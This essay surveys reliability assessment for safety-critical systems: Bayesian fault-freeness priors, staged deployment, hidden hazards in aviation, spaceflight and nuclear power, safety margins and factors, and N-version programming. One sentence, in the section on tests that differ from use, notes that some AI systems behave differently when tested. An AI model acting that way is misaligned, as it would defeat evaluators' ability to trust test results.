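These calculations ignore how the car or program was developed. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, and that these give some confidence before it drives a mile. The post still maintains that strong claims are hard to prove.

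Littlewood and Strigini had doubted that prior confidence could make up for limited testing. They considered an engineer who wants to be 50 percent confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. In their examples, she had to be nearly 50 percent confident before the test, so the test added almost nothing.

Twenty years later Strigini returned to the problem with a different kind of prior belief. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from the probability that the software has no faults at all that could violate its safety requirements. Engineers can support this with proofs, inspections and the other evidence in a safety case. If p is the probability that the system has no faults, and q is now its failure probability per demand if it has some, then

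P(survive n demands) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

A system without faults survives any number of demands, which gives the first term. The second covers a faulty system that happens not to fail. With p = 0.9 and q = 1 in 10,000, the probability of surviving 1,000 demands is

0.9 + (0.1 × 0.905) ≈ 0.99.

Over 100,000 demands, the second term nearly vanishes and the probability of no failure is about 0.90. This probability never falls below p, however long the system runs. An engineer who relied on the failure rate alone would need to show a rate of about one failure per million demands to reach the same probability over 100,000 demands.

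The second term still matters. Rushby, in *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, points out that if regulators approve ten types of aircraft with p = 0.9, they should expect one to have faults. If those faults caused a crash once in 100 flights, the absence of faults in the other nine types would do little to reassure passengers.

### The worst prior

Nobody knows q, and a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible value of it. Engineers rarely have grounds for such detailed judgements. In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst states only what she can justify, such as p = 0.9. She then uses the prior distribution that gives the lowest confidence in the result she wants, among all those that fit her statement.

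Suppose that a system has survived n demands and has to survive m more. If it has a single failure probability q when faulty, its chance is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ].

Suppose p = 0.9 and the system has handled 1,000 demands without failure, with 1,000 more to come. If q were 1 in 10, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, so this one is almost certainly free of faults. If q were 1 in 100,000, the system might well be faulty but would probably survive the next 1,000 demands anyway. The chance of survival is lowest, at 97.4 percent, when q is about 1 in 1,400. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading the belief over several values of q cannot make this chance any lower.

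Which prior is most pessimistic depends on what is being predicted. An analyst who assumes that a faulty system fails half the time would be almost certain after 20 successes that the system has no faults, even though her assumption may seem cautious. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore warn against reusing a prior that is pessimistic for one prediction to make another.

The table below shows the worst-case results for different lengths of future use. The first column of results uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no prior evidence.

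| Future use compared with the failure-free record | No prior evidence | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as long | 91% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Equally long | 50% | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| Ten times as long | 9% | 59.6% | 92.7% |

Most of the confidence in the bottom row comes from p. Rushby says the probability of survival is well above the minimum that p guarantees if the record covers more than a tenth of the total use. "Well above" seems too strong when the minimum is 90 percent and the result is about 93 percent.

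Car makers can use the method too. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), relatively high prior confidence in a car's reliability could reduce the failure-free miles it needs to a feasible number.

### Using the system in stages

An aircraft type may make 100 million flights over its lifetime, and no test programme can supply even a tenth of that. But at first the regulator needs confidence only in the early flights. Few aircraft enter service at the start, and flight tests may be enough to justify confidence in their first six months. If nothing goes wrong, that experience justifies confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. Rushby credits Strigini and Povyakalo with this explanation of how aircraft software certification works. He calls it a rational reconstruction, meaning that it fits what regulators do, although they may not reason this way.

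Suppose that p is 0.9 and each stage doubles the total number of flights. The chance of getting through ten stages is at least 90 percent, because an aircraft without faults passes every stage. The table gives at least a 97.4 percent chance of getting through any one stage, given success so far, and multiplying ten of these together gives a weaker bound of 77 percent. This bound is weaker because it uses the worst value of q for each stage, and that value changes from one stage to the next, while a single aircraft type has only one q.

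Staging limits the number of people exposed while the evidence is weak, but it does not protect the first passengers. If the software is faulty, a crash may be what reveals it. One failure reduces p to zero, and the operator must ground and repair the fleet. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommend pilot studies, with regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

### When tests differ from use

A record supports a prediction only if future demands resemble past ones. Suppose an automatic brake never fails on dry roads but fails once in 100 times on ice. Engineers test it 3,000 times, with ice in 1 percent of the tests. The brake has a 74 percent chance of passing every test. If it does, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. In a northern winter, with ice on 20 percent of demands, the true failure rate is 1 in 500, twice that bound.

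After a colleague quoted the mileage needed to match the human crash rate, Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the cars must encounter the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often. Some AI systems pose a further problem because they behave differently when they are being tested.

A claim that software has no faults depends less on how common each condition is. If the brake's software handles both icy and dry roads correctly, it does not matter how often the roads are icy. The claim would not cover conditions outside the range the engineers considered.

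Repetition can also make a record look like more evidence than it is. If the 3,000 tests consist of 30 situations repeated 100 times each, and the software always responds to a given situation in the same way, the engineers have effectively run only 30 trials, and the bound is about 1 in 10. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may depend on one another.

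### Failures that nobody notices

"No failures" means no failures that anyone noticed. If testers catch only half of all failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/n for the rate of caught failures, so the upper limit for the rate of all failures is 6/n. Butler and Finelli note that judging whether each output is correct can take much longer than running the program.

If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no collision follows, the outcome does not show whether the braking prevented a crash or was unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, say that analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, using a simulation that may itself be wrong. They also study records that count a monitor's failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers.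 Analysts who use such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

### Systems that change

Each update to a program creates a somewhat different program. According to Littlewood and Strigini, there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a program, and some large systems reach a point where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

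The strictest response is to start counting again after every change. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would cover about 1.8 million miles in a month. If the developer updated the software monthly and restarted the count, a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 164 per 100 million miles, roughly 150 times the rate for human drivers. Salako and Muhammad cite newer methods that reuse some of the old evidence, but to use one of these, the developer has to justify assuming that the change was an improvement.

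### When p is wrong

Because p sets the minimum probability of long-term survival, overstating p also overstates the chance of survival. An analyst who claims a p of 0.9 when she can justify only 0.5 would report a 92.7 percent chance of surviving ten times as long as the past record, instead of the justified 59.6 percent.

She might base p on the developer's earlier products. By the rule for the bent coin, eight successes in eight projects would give the next one a 0.9 probability of success. But Strigini and Povyakalo point out that nobody can be certain the eight products had no faults. The products may only have run for a long time without trouble. The new product may also differ from them in ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini say that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity.

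Rushby says that failures of the assurance process, such as those behind the 737 Max crashes and the Fukushima nuclear accident, do not invalidate his analysis. The formula remains valid, but these failures are evidence about p. An analyst who derives p from an industry's good record has to allow for the possibility that the developer being assessed did not follow the process that produced that record.

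## Unknown unknowns and attempts to estimate their size

A developer can follow a sound assurance process and still miss a hazard. A hazard missing from the analysts' list adds nothing to the estimated risk, as if it were impossible. Researchers have tried to estimate how much risk is left out this way, using experiments, incident records and the histories of rockets and reactors.

### Three ways to miss a hazard

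Suppose a chemical plant starts storing a new solvent, and two years later the solvent reacts with a tank's seals and the tank bursts. The plant's analysts may have missed this because no chemist had seen the reaction. Or a plant abroad may have reported it, but the analysts never came across the report. Or they may have listed the reaction, decided the tank would never get warm enough for it, and given it a probability of one in 10 million.

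Terje Aven makes the same division among black swans, which he defines as extreme events that are surprising given what people know and believe. These events may be unknown to scientists, known to somebody but not to the analysts, or known to the analysts but dismissed as too improbable to matter. Only research or experience will reveal a reaction that nobody has seen, but the analysts could have found the foreign report by asking more people, and a reviewer could have challenged the estimate of one in 10 million by asking for the tank's temperature records.

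If the analysts never thought of the reaction, it was an unknown unknown in their assessment, even if somebody abroad knew about it. If they listed it but set its probability far too low, it was an underappreciated risk. The nuclear industry's term "completeness uncertainty" covers only what an assessment leaves out, so it does not apply if the analysts listed the reaction and wrongly put its probability at one in 10 million.

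Whether a hazard counts as unknown also depends on how specifically one describes it. The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank struck the wing during launch. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, call this an underappreciated risk, because engineers already knew that foam could damage the orbiter. Massie and Morris, in *Risk Acceptance Personality Paradigm*, treat it as an unknown unknown, because the foam struck much harder than anyone believed it could. Engineers had identified foam strikes on the wing as a hazard, but had not identified that a strike could punch a large hole, like the 16-by-17-inch one that foam made in tests after the accident.

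The fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 on the ground in 1967 is a similar case. Massie and Morris quote the astronaut Frank Borman, who told the US Senate that NASA had studied fire in flight and planned to put it out by venting the cabin to a vacuum. But nobody had fully recognised the danger of an ignition in pure oxygen, and NASA did not classify the ground test as hazardous.

### The Aloha Airlines accident

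On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet during a short flight between Hawaiian islands. A flight attendant died and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the plane. Downer (2010) uses the accident in *Anatomy of a Disaster* to argue that some disasters result from engineering beliefs that were reasonable but false.

Boeing's engineers had expected fuselages to crack. They divided the skin into panels 10 inches square and put straps around each to stop a tear from spreading, so that a rupture would open a small flap and let the air out without breaking up the aircraft. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches, because they thought the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade. When they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, it tore as they had predicted. They also pressurised and depressurised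 a half-section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design life, without producing a major crack.

The Aloha aircraft was in a different condition from the test fuselage. It was 19 years old and flew in warm, salty air. Poor bonding had let salt water between the sheets of its skin, and the corrosion put stress on the rivets, causing tiny cracks around their holes. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed that none could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. On this aircraft, a row of them joined into a single crack too long for the straps to control.

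Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a false technical assumption that people had good reasons to hold. He contrasts it with the "normal accidents" of the sociologist Charles Perrow, in which several trivial faults combine in a way nobody could have predicted. The faults at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 included a blocked filter, closed backup valves and a warning light hidden behind a tag. That combination may never occur again, but a false belief about metal will keep causing accidents until engineers correct it. In 1954, two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months before investigators discovered that their square windows concentrated stress at the corners. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be most common in innovative designs, where engineers have the least experience to correct false assumptions.

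One objection is that there were warnings. The sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters in the 1970s and found that unheeded warnings had preceded them all. In the Aloha case, the industry had long known that some early 737s had flaws that made their skins crack, and the official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance. Downer replies that such signs look like warnings only in hindsight. Any working machine has many small irregularities, and an inspector could have seen the cracks without knowing what they meant.

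His reply is convincing about how the cracks joined up, which engineers had not expected, but less so about the tests. When some 737s approached the end of their design life, Boeing also tested an old fuselage, but it too was properly bonded and had not flown in Hawaii. If engineers knew that some aircraft had bonding flaws, they had reason to doubt that testing a sound fuselage, for any number of cycles, provided evidence about those aircraft. The accident seems to have involved both an unknown mechanism and a known defect that people took too lightly.

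Downer also argues that there may be nothing to notice before an accident, since no procedure can infallibly tell a flawed design from a sound one. But a warning sign can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Judging whether the cracks were a useful warning requires knowing how many aircraft had similar cracks and never failed. If thousands did, inspectors had little reason to single out this aircraft.

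Better engineers might have prevented this accident, but they could not have tested every assumption in every condition. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that undetectable errors can survive even the most rigorous assessment. He attributes the reliability of modern airliners largely to decades of cautious design and lessons from hundreds of accidents, experience that a new technology has not had time to accumulate.

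### The car that would not start

Analysts who suspect that their list is incomplete can add a branch called "all other problems" and give it a probability. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people do this, using a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for all other problems. Some college students saw this tree, while others saw a version without three of the named branches. Both groups estimated each branch's share of failures.

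Students with the full tree put 7.8 percent of failures under "all other problems", and 39.0 percent under the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism together. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put

7.8 + 39.0 = 46.8 percent

under "all other problems". They put only 14.0 percent there. Another group's tree lacked the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. The figure should have been 61.1 percent, and they gave 22.7 percent. Both groups had moved most of the missing probability to the branches they could see.

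Garage mechanics did better, but they raised their estimate for "all other problems" only about half as much as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports later research in which people who knew more about a subject were also less biased, but still did not fully correct for the missing branches.

One explanation is that people do not think of causes they are not shown. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two others, that people are unsure what the labels cover and that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* suggests a further explanation, that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. Each category would start at about 14 percent if there were seven, and at 25 percent if there were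 four. This would also explain why Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting a branch in two made it seem more important. Even leading experts in decision analysis showed the bias.

If people do start from equal shares, the full tree may have misled them too, for example by drawing attention to vandalism. The 46.8 percent is then only the share needed for consistency with the first group, and the true share could be higher or lower. The car was also an easy test, since many of the students could probably have named the ignition system if somebody had asked what was missing. A panel that judges a reactor's fault tree reasonably complete could not name a failure mechanism that nobody has discovered, even if asked.

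### Incidents seen only once

An incident record offers an estimate that does not depend on how complete a list looks. Suppose a railway has 200 incident reports sorted by type, and 12 of them are the only report of their type. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953, based on an idea he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next incident will be of a type not yet in the record. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of incidents:

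12 / 200 = 0.06, or 6 percent.

To see why, suppose we draw one of the 200 reports at random and treat it as the newest. The chance that the other 199 contain nothing like it is exactly 12 in 200. If incidents continue to arise as they have in the past, the chance that the next one is of a new kind should be about the same.

This reasoning assumes that the incidents are independent, that the mix of types stays the same, and that staff report new types as reliably as familiar ones. The result also depends on how staff sort the reports. A clerk who files every door fault under "doors" will have fewer types that occur only once than a clerk who separates doors jammed by ice from doors jammed by luggage.

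Repairs can raise the share of incidents that are of a new type. Suppose the railway has 20 incidents a year, of which 6 percent, or about 1.2, are of a new type. If engineers could fix every type in the record without creating new problems, the next year would have only about 1.2 incidents, all of a new type. The 6 percent would then be far too low as a share of incidents, although new types would still appear at about the same rate.

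The estimate also doesn't measure severity. A railway's unseen types may all be minor door faults, or they may include a bridge collapse. If one in 100,000 incidents is a bridge collapse, collapses account for only one six-thousandth of the 6 percent, and 200 reports will almost certainly not contain one. Collapses could still be the largest part of the railway's risk.

### The Shuttle's risk in hindsight

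Benjamin and colleagues compare predictions with actual losses, mostly from the space programme, to estimate how much of the serious risk analysts miss. They count unknown and underappreciated risks together and compare the total risk with the part that a thorough PRA would have found.

Predictions of the Shuttle's risk varied widely. In 1982 a consultancy relied on engineering judgement and put the probability of losing the crew on a flight between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another firm relied more on failure data and got about 1 in 35. In 1995 NASA's first in-house PRA, which had a limited scope, gave 1 in 131. Full models made after the Columbia accident gave between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90.

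NASA analysts later applied a full model to the Shuttle as it had been at each launch. They put the risk of the first flight at about 1 in 12. The redesign after the 1986 Challenger accident reduced the risk by about 40 percent. The risk later rose by about 80 percent, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris began to hit the orbiter. Changes after Columbia then reduced it by about 35 percent.

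One of the three researchers then estimated what a PRA would have found if neither accident had happened. The accidents had revealed two scenarios, a solid rocket motor failure and a debris strike during ascent, and he lowered their probabilities in the model's results to the values assessed after the improvements. By his estimate, the actual risk was about 5 times what a detailed PRA would have found before flight 25, on which Challenger broke up, and about 3 times before flight 87.

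Neither half of this comparison is an observation. Nobody carried out the detailed PRA before flight 25, and the person who reconstructed its result knew which two numbers to lower. The "actual" risk also comes from a model. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on every flight, the chance of the 24 successful flights before Challenger would have been

(11/12)²⁴ ≈ 0.12,

so NASA would have been fairly lucky to get that far. The predictions that people did make were wrong by very different factors. Measured against 1 in 12, the 1983 figure was about 3 times too low, and the 1982 range was between about 80 and 800 times too low.

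Engineers knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the rocket's joints could fail in the cold, so Benjamin and colleagues class the Challenger accident as underappreciated too. They blame poorly validated models and overconfidence after earlier successes. They think tests before the first flight had already found most of the unknown problems. The factors of 5 and 3 therefore show how badly people underrated two known hazards, but don't measure the risk from hazards that nobody had thought of.

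### Early rockets

Rockets have failed often enough to provide better statistics. Benjamin and colleagues collected the records of 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of these had launched at least five times by 1999, and 21 of their 75 early launches failed, or 28 percent. Across all 19 systems, 251 of 3,665 launches failed, or about 7 percent, so the early failure rate was about 4 times the overall rate.

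That factor depends on how the systems are weighted. The Russian Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which Benjamin and colleagues treat as one system, made 1,573 of the 3,665 launches, so they strongly affect the overall rate, but they made only five of the 75 early launches. If each of the fifteen systems has equal weight, the average overall failure rate is about 12 percent, and the early rate is only 2.3 times as high. Without the two systems that had little time to improve because they made twelve launches or fewer, the factor is about 3.

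A failure rate can fall because engineers discover unknown causes of failure or because they fix weaknesses they already knew about. Benjamin and colleagues try to separate the two by looking at how the failure rates of several rockets fell over time, since few of the early programmes had a PRA. For Soyuz and Molniya, built under extreme time pressure, they estimate that the initial risk was about 10 times the known risk. For the American Atlas, which failed ten times in its first 19 flights, the factor was about 3. For Delta it was about 1, because its designers started from an earlier rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other methods applied to the same data give very different initial failure rates, some higher and some lower.

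They also find that the total risk of a launch system typically halves in about 40 flights, as engineers remove each cause once it has produced a failure. A system that flies twice a year would take about 20 years to halve its risk.

### Three core melts

In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full nuclear PRA, predicted one core-melt accident in 20,000 reactor-years for American plants. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, and core-melt accidents had occurred at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident in 5,000 reactor-years, or 4 times the predicted rate.

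Chance could account for much of the difference because there were so few accidents. At the predicted rate, the expected number of accidents was 0.75, and the probability of three or more was about 4 percent. A 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from slightly below the predicted rate to nearly 12 times it.

The figure also depends on what counts as one accident. Cores melted in three reactors at Fukushima, but Benjamin and colleagues count a single accident because all the damage had one initiating event. Counting reactors instead would give five core melts, or 6.6 times the prediction. They also note that two of the accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate 10 times the prediction. They conclude that the total risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the study's figure. But a count that stops soon after an accident tends to exaggerate the rate.

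They then classify the causes. At Three Mile Island the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the 1975 study had not considered, and at Chernobyl operators made errors of a kind that no risk analysis then covered. They regard Fukushima as a known risk, which leaves one accident from known causes in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the 1975 study's prediction. They concede that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk, in which case known causes would have produced no accidents and the apparent agreement with the study would disappear.

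The choice of reactors also matters, because the prediction was for American plants and only Three Mile Island was American. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that the study did not analyse. A worldwide count is a reasonable way to judge how far nuclear engineers in general underestimated accidents, but it is a poor test of the American prediction.

### From the record to a margin

Engineers routinely keep reserves for cost, weight and schedule. Benjamin and colleagues want similar reserves for the probability of an accident. In *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) explain how NASA could apply one. The agency sets a threshold for the highest risk it will tolerate on early flights and a stricter goal for the long term. Analysts would subtract a margin for unknown and underappreciated risks from the threshold, and the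 PRA result would have to be no higher than what remained. The margin would shrink as flights revealed problems and engineers fixed them.

Benjamin and colleagues express the margin as a multiple of the known risk:

| Margin | Kind of system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or equivalent, with a risk that has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz/Molniya after 125 flights |
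| About 1 | New, with familiar technology, little time pressure, open management and safety ahead of cost | Delta |
| About 2 | New, with moderate time pressure, fairly hierarchical management and cost at least as important as safety | Atlas |
| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but open management and safety ahead of cost | The Shuttle, if it had flown from the start with the improvements made after Columbia |
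| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, hierarchical management and cost at least as important as safety | The Shuttle as it was |
| Up to 9 | New technology, extreme time pressure, very hierarchical management and cost well ahead of safety | Soyuz/Molniya |

Suppose the threshold for a new spacecraft is 1 chance in 200 of losing the crew. With a margin of 4, the total risk is five times the known risk, so the PRA result must be no higher than 1 in 1,000. With Delta's margin, it could be as high as 1 in 400.

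The conditions in the table come from earlier research on accidents as well as from the rockets. On the design side, Perrow argued that a fault can spread unpredictably between parts of a complex, tightly connected system, and Turner warned about designs scaled beyond their engineers' experience. Among organisational causes, Benjamin and colleagues list management that discourages people from passing on bad news, and weak oversight of work shared among several suppliers. They particularly emphasise pressure to meet optimistic schedules and budgets. One method for analysing human error estimates that people who constantly lack time make about five times as many mistakes.

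Benjamin and colleagues find further support in older studies of equipment that became more reliable with use. Hydro-mechanical devices began with failure rates up to 12 times their mature level, and US Army systems with rates up to 6 times. By analogy with the Shuttle, they attribute a factor of 2 of the improvement to better technology, and so put the total initial risk at about 6 and 3 times the known risk. These results resemble the rocket figures, but they depend on the factor of 2 taken from the Shuttle.

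### Testing the margins

Four launch programmes supply most of the evidence for the table, and the Shuttle appears in three of its six rows. Time pressure, management style and priorities mostly get worse together from one row to the next, so nobody can tell from these cases which matters most. Benjamin and colleagues also chose the conditions already knowing how each rocket had performed. A fairer test would rate the management and technology of rockets introduced after 1999, predict their early failure rates, and then compare the predictions with the records.

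Some entries in the table do not match the rest of the paper. The analysis of Delta finds almost no unknown or underappreciated risk, but the table gives it a margin of about 1. The original wording for Atlas includes new technology, which would make its conditions almost the same as those for a margin of 4. This looks like a misprint for "no new technology", but elsewhere the paper describes Atlas as designed from scratch.

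Multiplying the known risk raises another difficulty. Benjamin and colleagues argue that reducing known risks also reduces unknown ones, because many safety measures have wide effects. For example, after Columbia, NASA began to photograph the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, which also helped it find damage from meteoroids. They admit that this does not work for a narrow repair. Suppose the known risk is 1 in 1,000 and the margin is 4, for a total of 1 in 200. A repair to one valve halves the known risk, and the formula now gives a total of 1 in 400. If the repair did nothing about the other risks, the total is really

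0.0005 + 0.004 = 0.0045, or about 1 in 222.

Careless analysts would benefit in the same way, because overlooking half the known hazards would lower both their PRA result and their margin. Benjamin and colleagues try to prevent this by restricting the method to full-scope assessments whose results agree with experience of similar systems.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, begin with the total risk instead. The analyst first estimates the probability of failure from any cause, P_T, from the record of similar systems. If the PRA gives a probability P_K for the known causes, and the unknown causes are independent of them, the probability of failure from unknown causes is

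P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K).

Everett and Dezfuli note that launch vehicles have historically levelled off at about 1 failure in 200 launches, so they would doubt any claim that a new design fails less than once in 500. If a PRA gives 1 in 2,000 for a new rocket and the analyst expects 1 in 200 overall, unknown causes account for about 1 in 222, or nine-tenths of the total. In the full method, the analyst revises her overall estimate, P_T, based on the PRA and her judgement of what fraction of the risk such analyses usually capture.

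This makes the dependence on past systems explicit and lets a reviewer argue about whether the new rocket is similar enough to the old ones to be compared with them. It helps little with a machine unlike any before it. Everett and Dezfuli reply that someone with no belief about the total risk has no grounds even to suspect unknown causes. That seems wrong, because the lack of any similar machine is a good reason to suspect them. It does not, however, give the analyst a figure for P_T.

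## Engineering for hazards that nobody has listed

An engineer who builds a new kind of machine may have no figure for its total risk. She can still make it stronger than her calculations require, enclose it, or design it to stop when something goes wrong. These measures can protect against hazards she never thought of, though each protects only against certain kinds.

### Safety factors

*Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (Hansson, 2010) defines a safety factor as the largest burden people believe a system can bear without damage, divided by the largest burden they allow on it. A beam that can hold 30 tonnes has a safety factor of 3 if its owner allows at most 10 tonnes on it.

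*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists five problems that a safety factor should cover: heavier loads than expected, poorer materials, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. The reserve strength helps in the same way whichever of these occurs. A beam that should hold 30 tonnes can still hold 18 if its steel is 40 percent weaker than the supplier promised. If the designer also made a mistake and the real load is 15 tonnes, the beam survives. But all the problems use up the same reserve. If rust then takes 30 percent of the remaining strength, the beam can hold only 12.6 tonnes, and it breaks.

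Extra strength helps only against causes of failure that strength can resist. A beam ten times as strong as necessary will still fall if a flood washes away the ground under its supports, so a safety factor covers only some unknown failure mechanisms. Engineers also set separate factors for separate mechanisms, such as bending out of shape and fatigue (cracking under repeated loads), and a part with a large reserve against one may have little against the other.

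### Should a probability replace the factor?

Some engineers would rather design to a probability of failure. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that this probability should replace the ratio of strength to load, because the ratio has a range of possible values and no single one means much.

Take a floor beam and a crane beam, both with an average strength of 30 tonnes and an average load of 10. The crane beam's strength and load vary more. Their spreads appear below as standard deviations, with the chance of failure under two common assumptions about the shape of the variation:

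| | Floor beam | Crane beam |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of strength | 3 tonnes | 6 tonnes |
| Spread of load | 1 tonne | 4 tonnes |
| Chance of failure, normal curves | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 360 |
| Chance of failure, lognormal curves | 1 in 300 trillion | 1 in 260 |

The best argument for using probabilities is that someone who knew only that both beams had a safety factor of 3 would treat them alike, which would be a serious mistake.

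The best argument against relying on the table's figures is that some of them depend heavily on which curve is chosen. The choice hardly matters for the crane beam, but it changes the floor beam's figure by a factor of more than 30,000. Hansson points out that engineers often have too few data to tell which curve is right, because curves that agree in the middle can differ enormously at the extremes.

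Supporters of probabilistic design reply that the calculation can include doubts about the model. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Design* lists model error among the uncertainties that probability theory can take into account. In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder (2014) says that the Bayesian approach should in principle handle all the uncertainties, but notes that in practice engineers still use other safety concepts, such as designing for robustness. Hansson doubts that a calculation can correct for the possibility that it is wrong. The formula from Ord and colleagues is meant to do this, but it requires a guess about how great the danger would be if the argument were unsound.

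Hansson asks what a naval engineer should do if a risk assessment shows that a new ship is practically unsinkable and that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. He thinks she should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. If it understates the risk by a factor of 1,000, the cost per life saved falls to about $1 million. Someone could defend almost any safeguard this way, so the argument gives no rule for when to stop adding them. It is persuasive for lifeboats because they help no matter why the ship sinks, and because so many people would die without them.

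Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both approaches. They find probabilistic risk assessment particularly useful for setting priorities and judging what a safety measure achieves, but say that in most applications it cannot give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers without meaningful probabilities. Engineers can also combine the two approaches by using statistics to decide how large a safety factor should be, as Su (1961) argued in *Philosophical Aspects of Structural Design*.

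### Barriers, safe states and ways back

Defence in depth means arranging several barriers so that each can still work if the ones before it fail. Hansson's example is the Swedish plan to seal nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. If a canister fails for a reason nobody foresaw, the clay may still hold the waste. Hansson says the plan has more barriers than it needs by the usual standards of PRA.

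A containment building can protect against hazards that nobody has listed, because it blocks a release whatever damaged the core. The one at Three Mile Island kept in most of the radioactive material in 1979, although the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had not predicted how the accident would develop. Containment would not help against a hazard that bypasses it, such as a leak through a pipe that runs outside the building.

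A fail-safe system goes to a harmless state when something breaks. For example, a train stops if the driver lets go of the dead man's handle. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two separately written programs that control railway signals near Gothenburg. If the programs disagree, the signals turn red, and nobody has to know which program is wrong or why.

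Under this arrangement, a mistake by either program stops the trains, so if each program makes a mistake once in 1,000 hours, at different times, the trains will stop about once in 500 hours. The arrangement also needs a safe state, such as a stopped train, and an aircraft in flight has none. If both programs make the same mistake, their outputs will agree and the signals may stay green.

Operators can also keep the ability to reverse a change. A factory that tries a new solvent can keep the old equipment ready until it has some experience with the solvent. This protects against any harm that appears while the old equipment is still there, but not against cancer that the solvent causes 20 years later. Introducing the solvent in stages at least limits how many people it would harm in that case.

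### Twenty-seven programs

Barriers add little if one flaw defeats them all, as a shared cause defeated the two pumps. Identical copies of a part protect against wear but not against a mistake in its design, so engineers sometimes use diverse redundancy, in which the copies have different designs. For software, several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's answer. If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 inputs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about

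3 × 0.001² = 0.000003,

or 3 inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Twenty-seven students each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, worked alone from the same specification. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

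Six programs never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight of the programs failed together on two inputs.

Students who had never met made the same mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of all the faults appeared in at least two programs.

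Voting among three programs still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, give an average failure rate of about 1 in 1,400 for single programs and 1 in 25,000 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have averaged about 1 in 900,000. An analyst who assumed independence would have understated the risk by a factor of more than 30.

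### The dispute and the repeats

The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to develop the method, criticized the experiment together with several former students. They said the programming was casual, the testing was inadequate, and the six-page specification left little room for diversity. They conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

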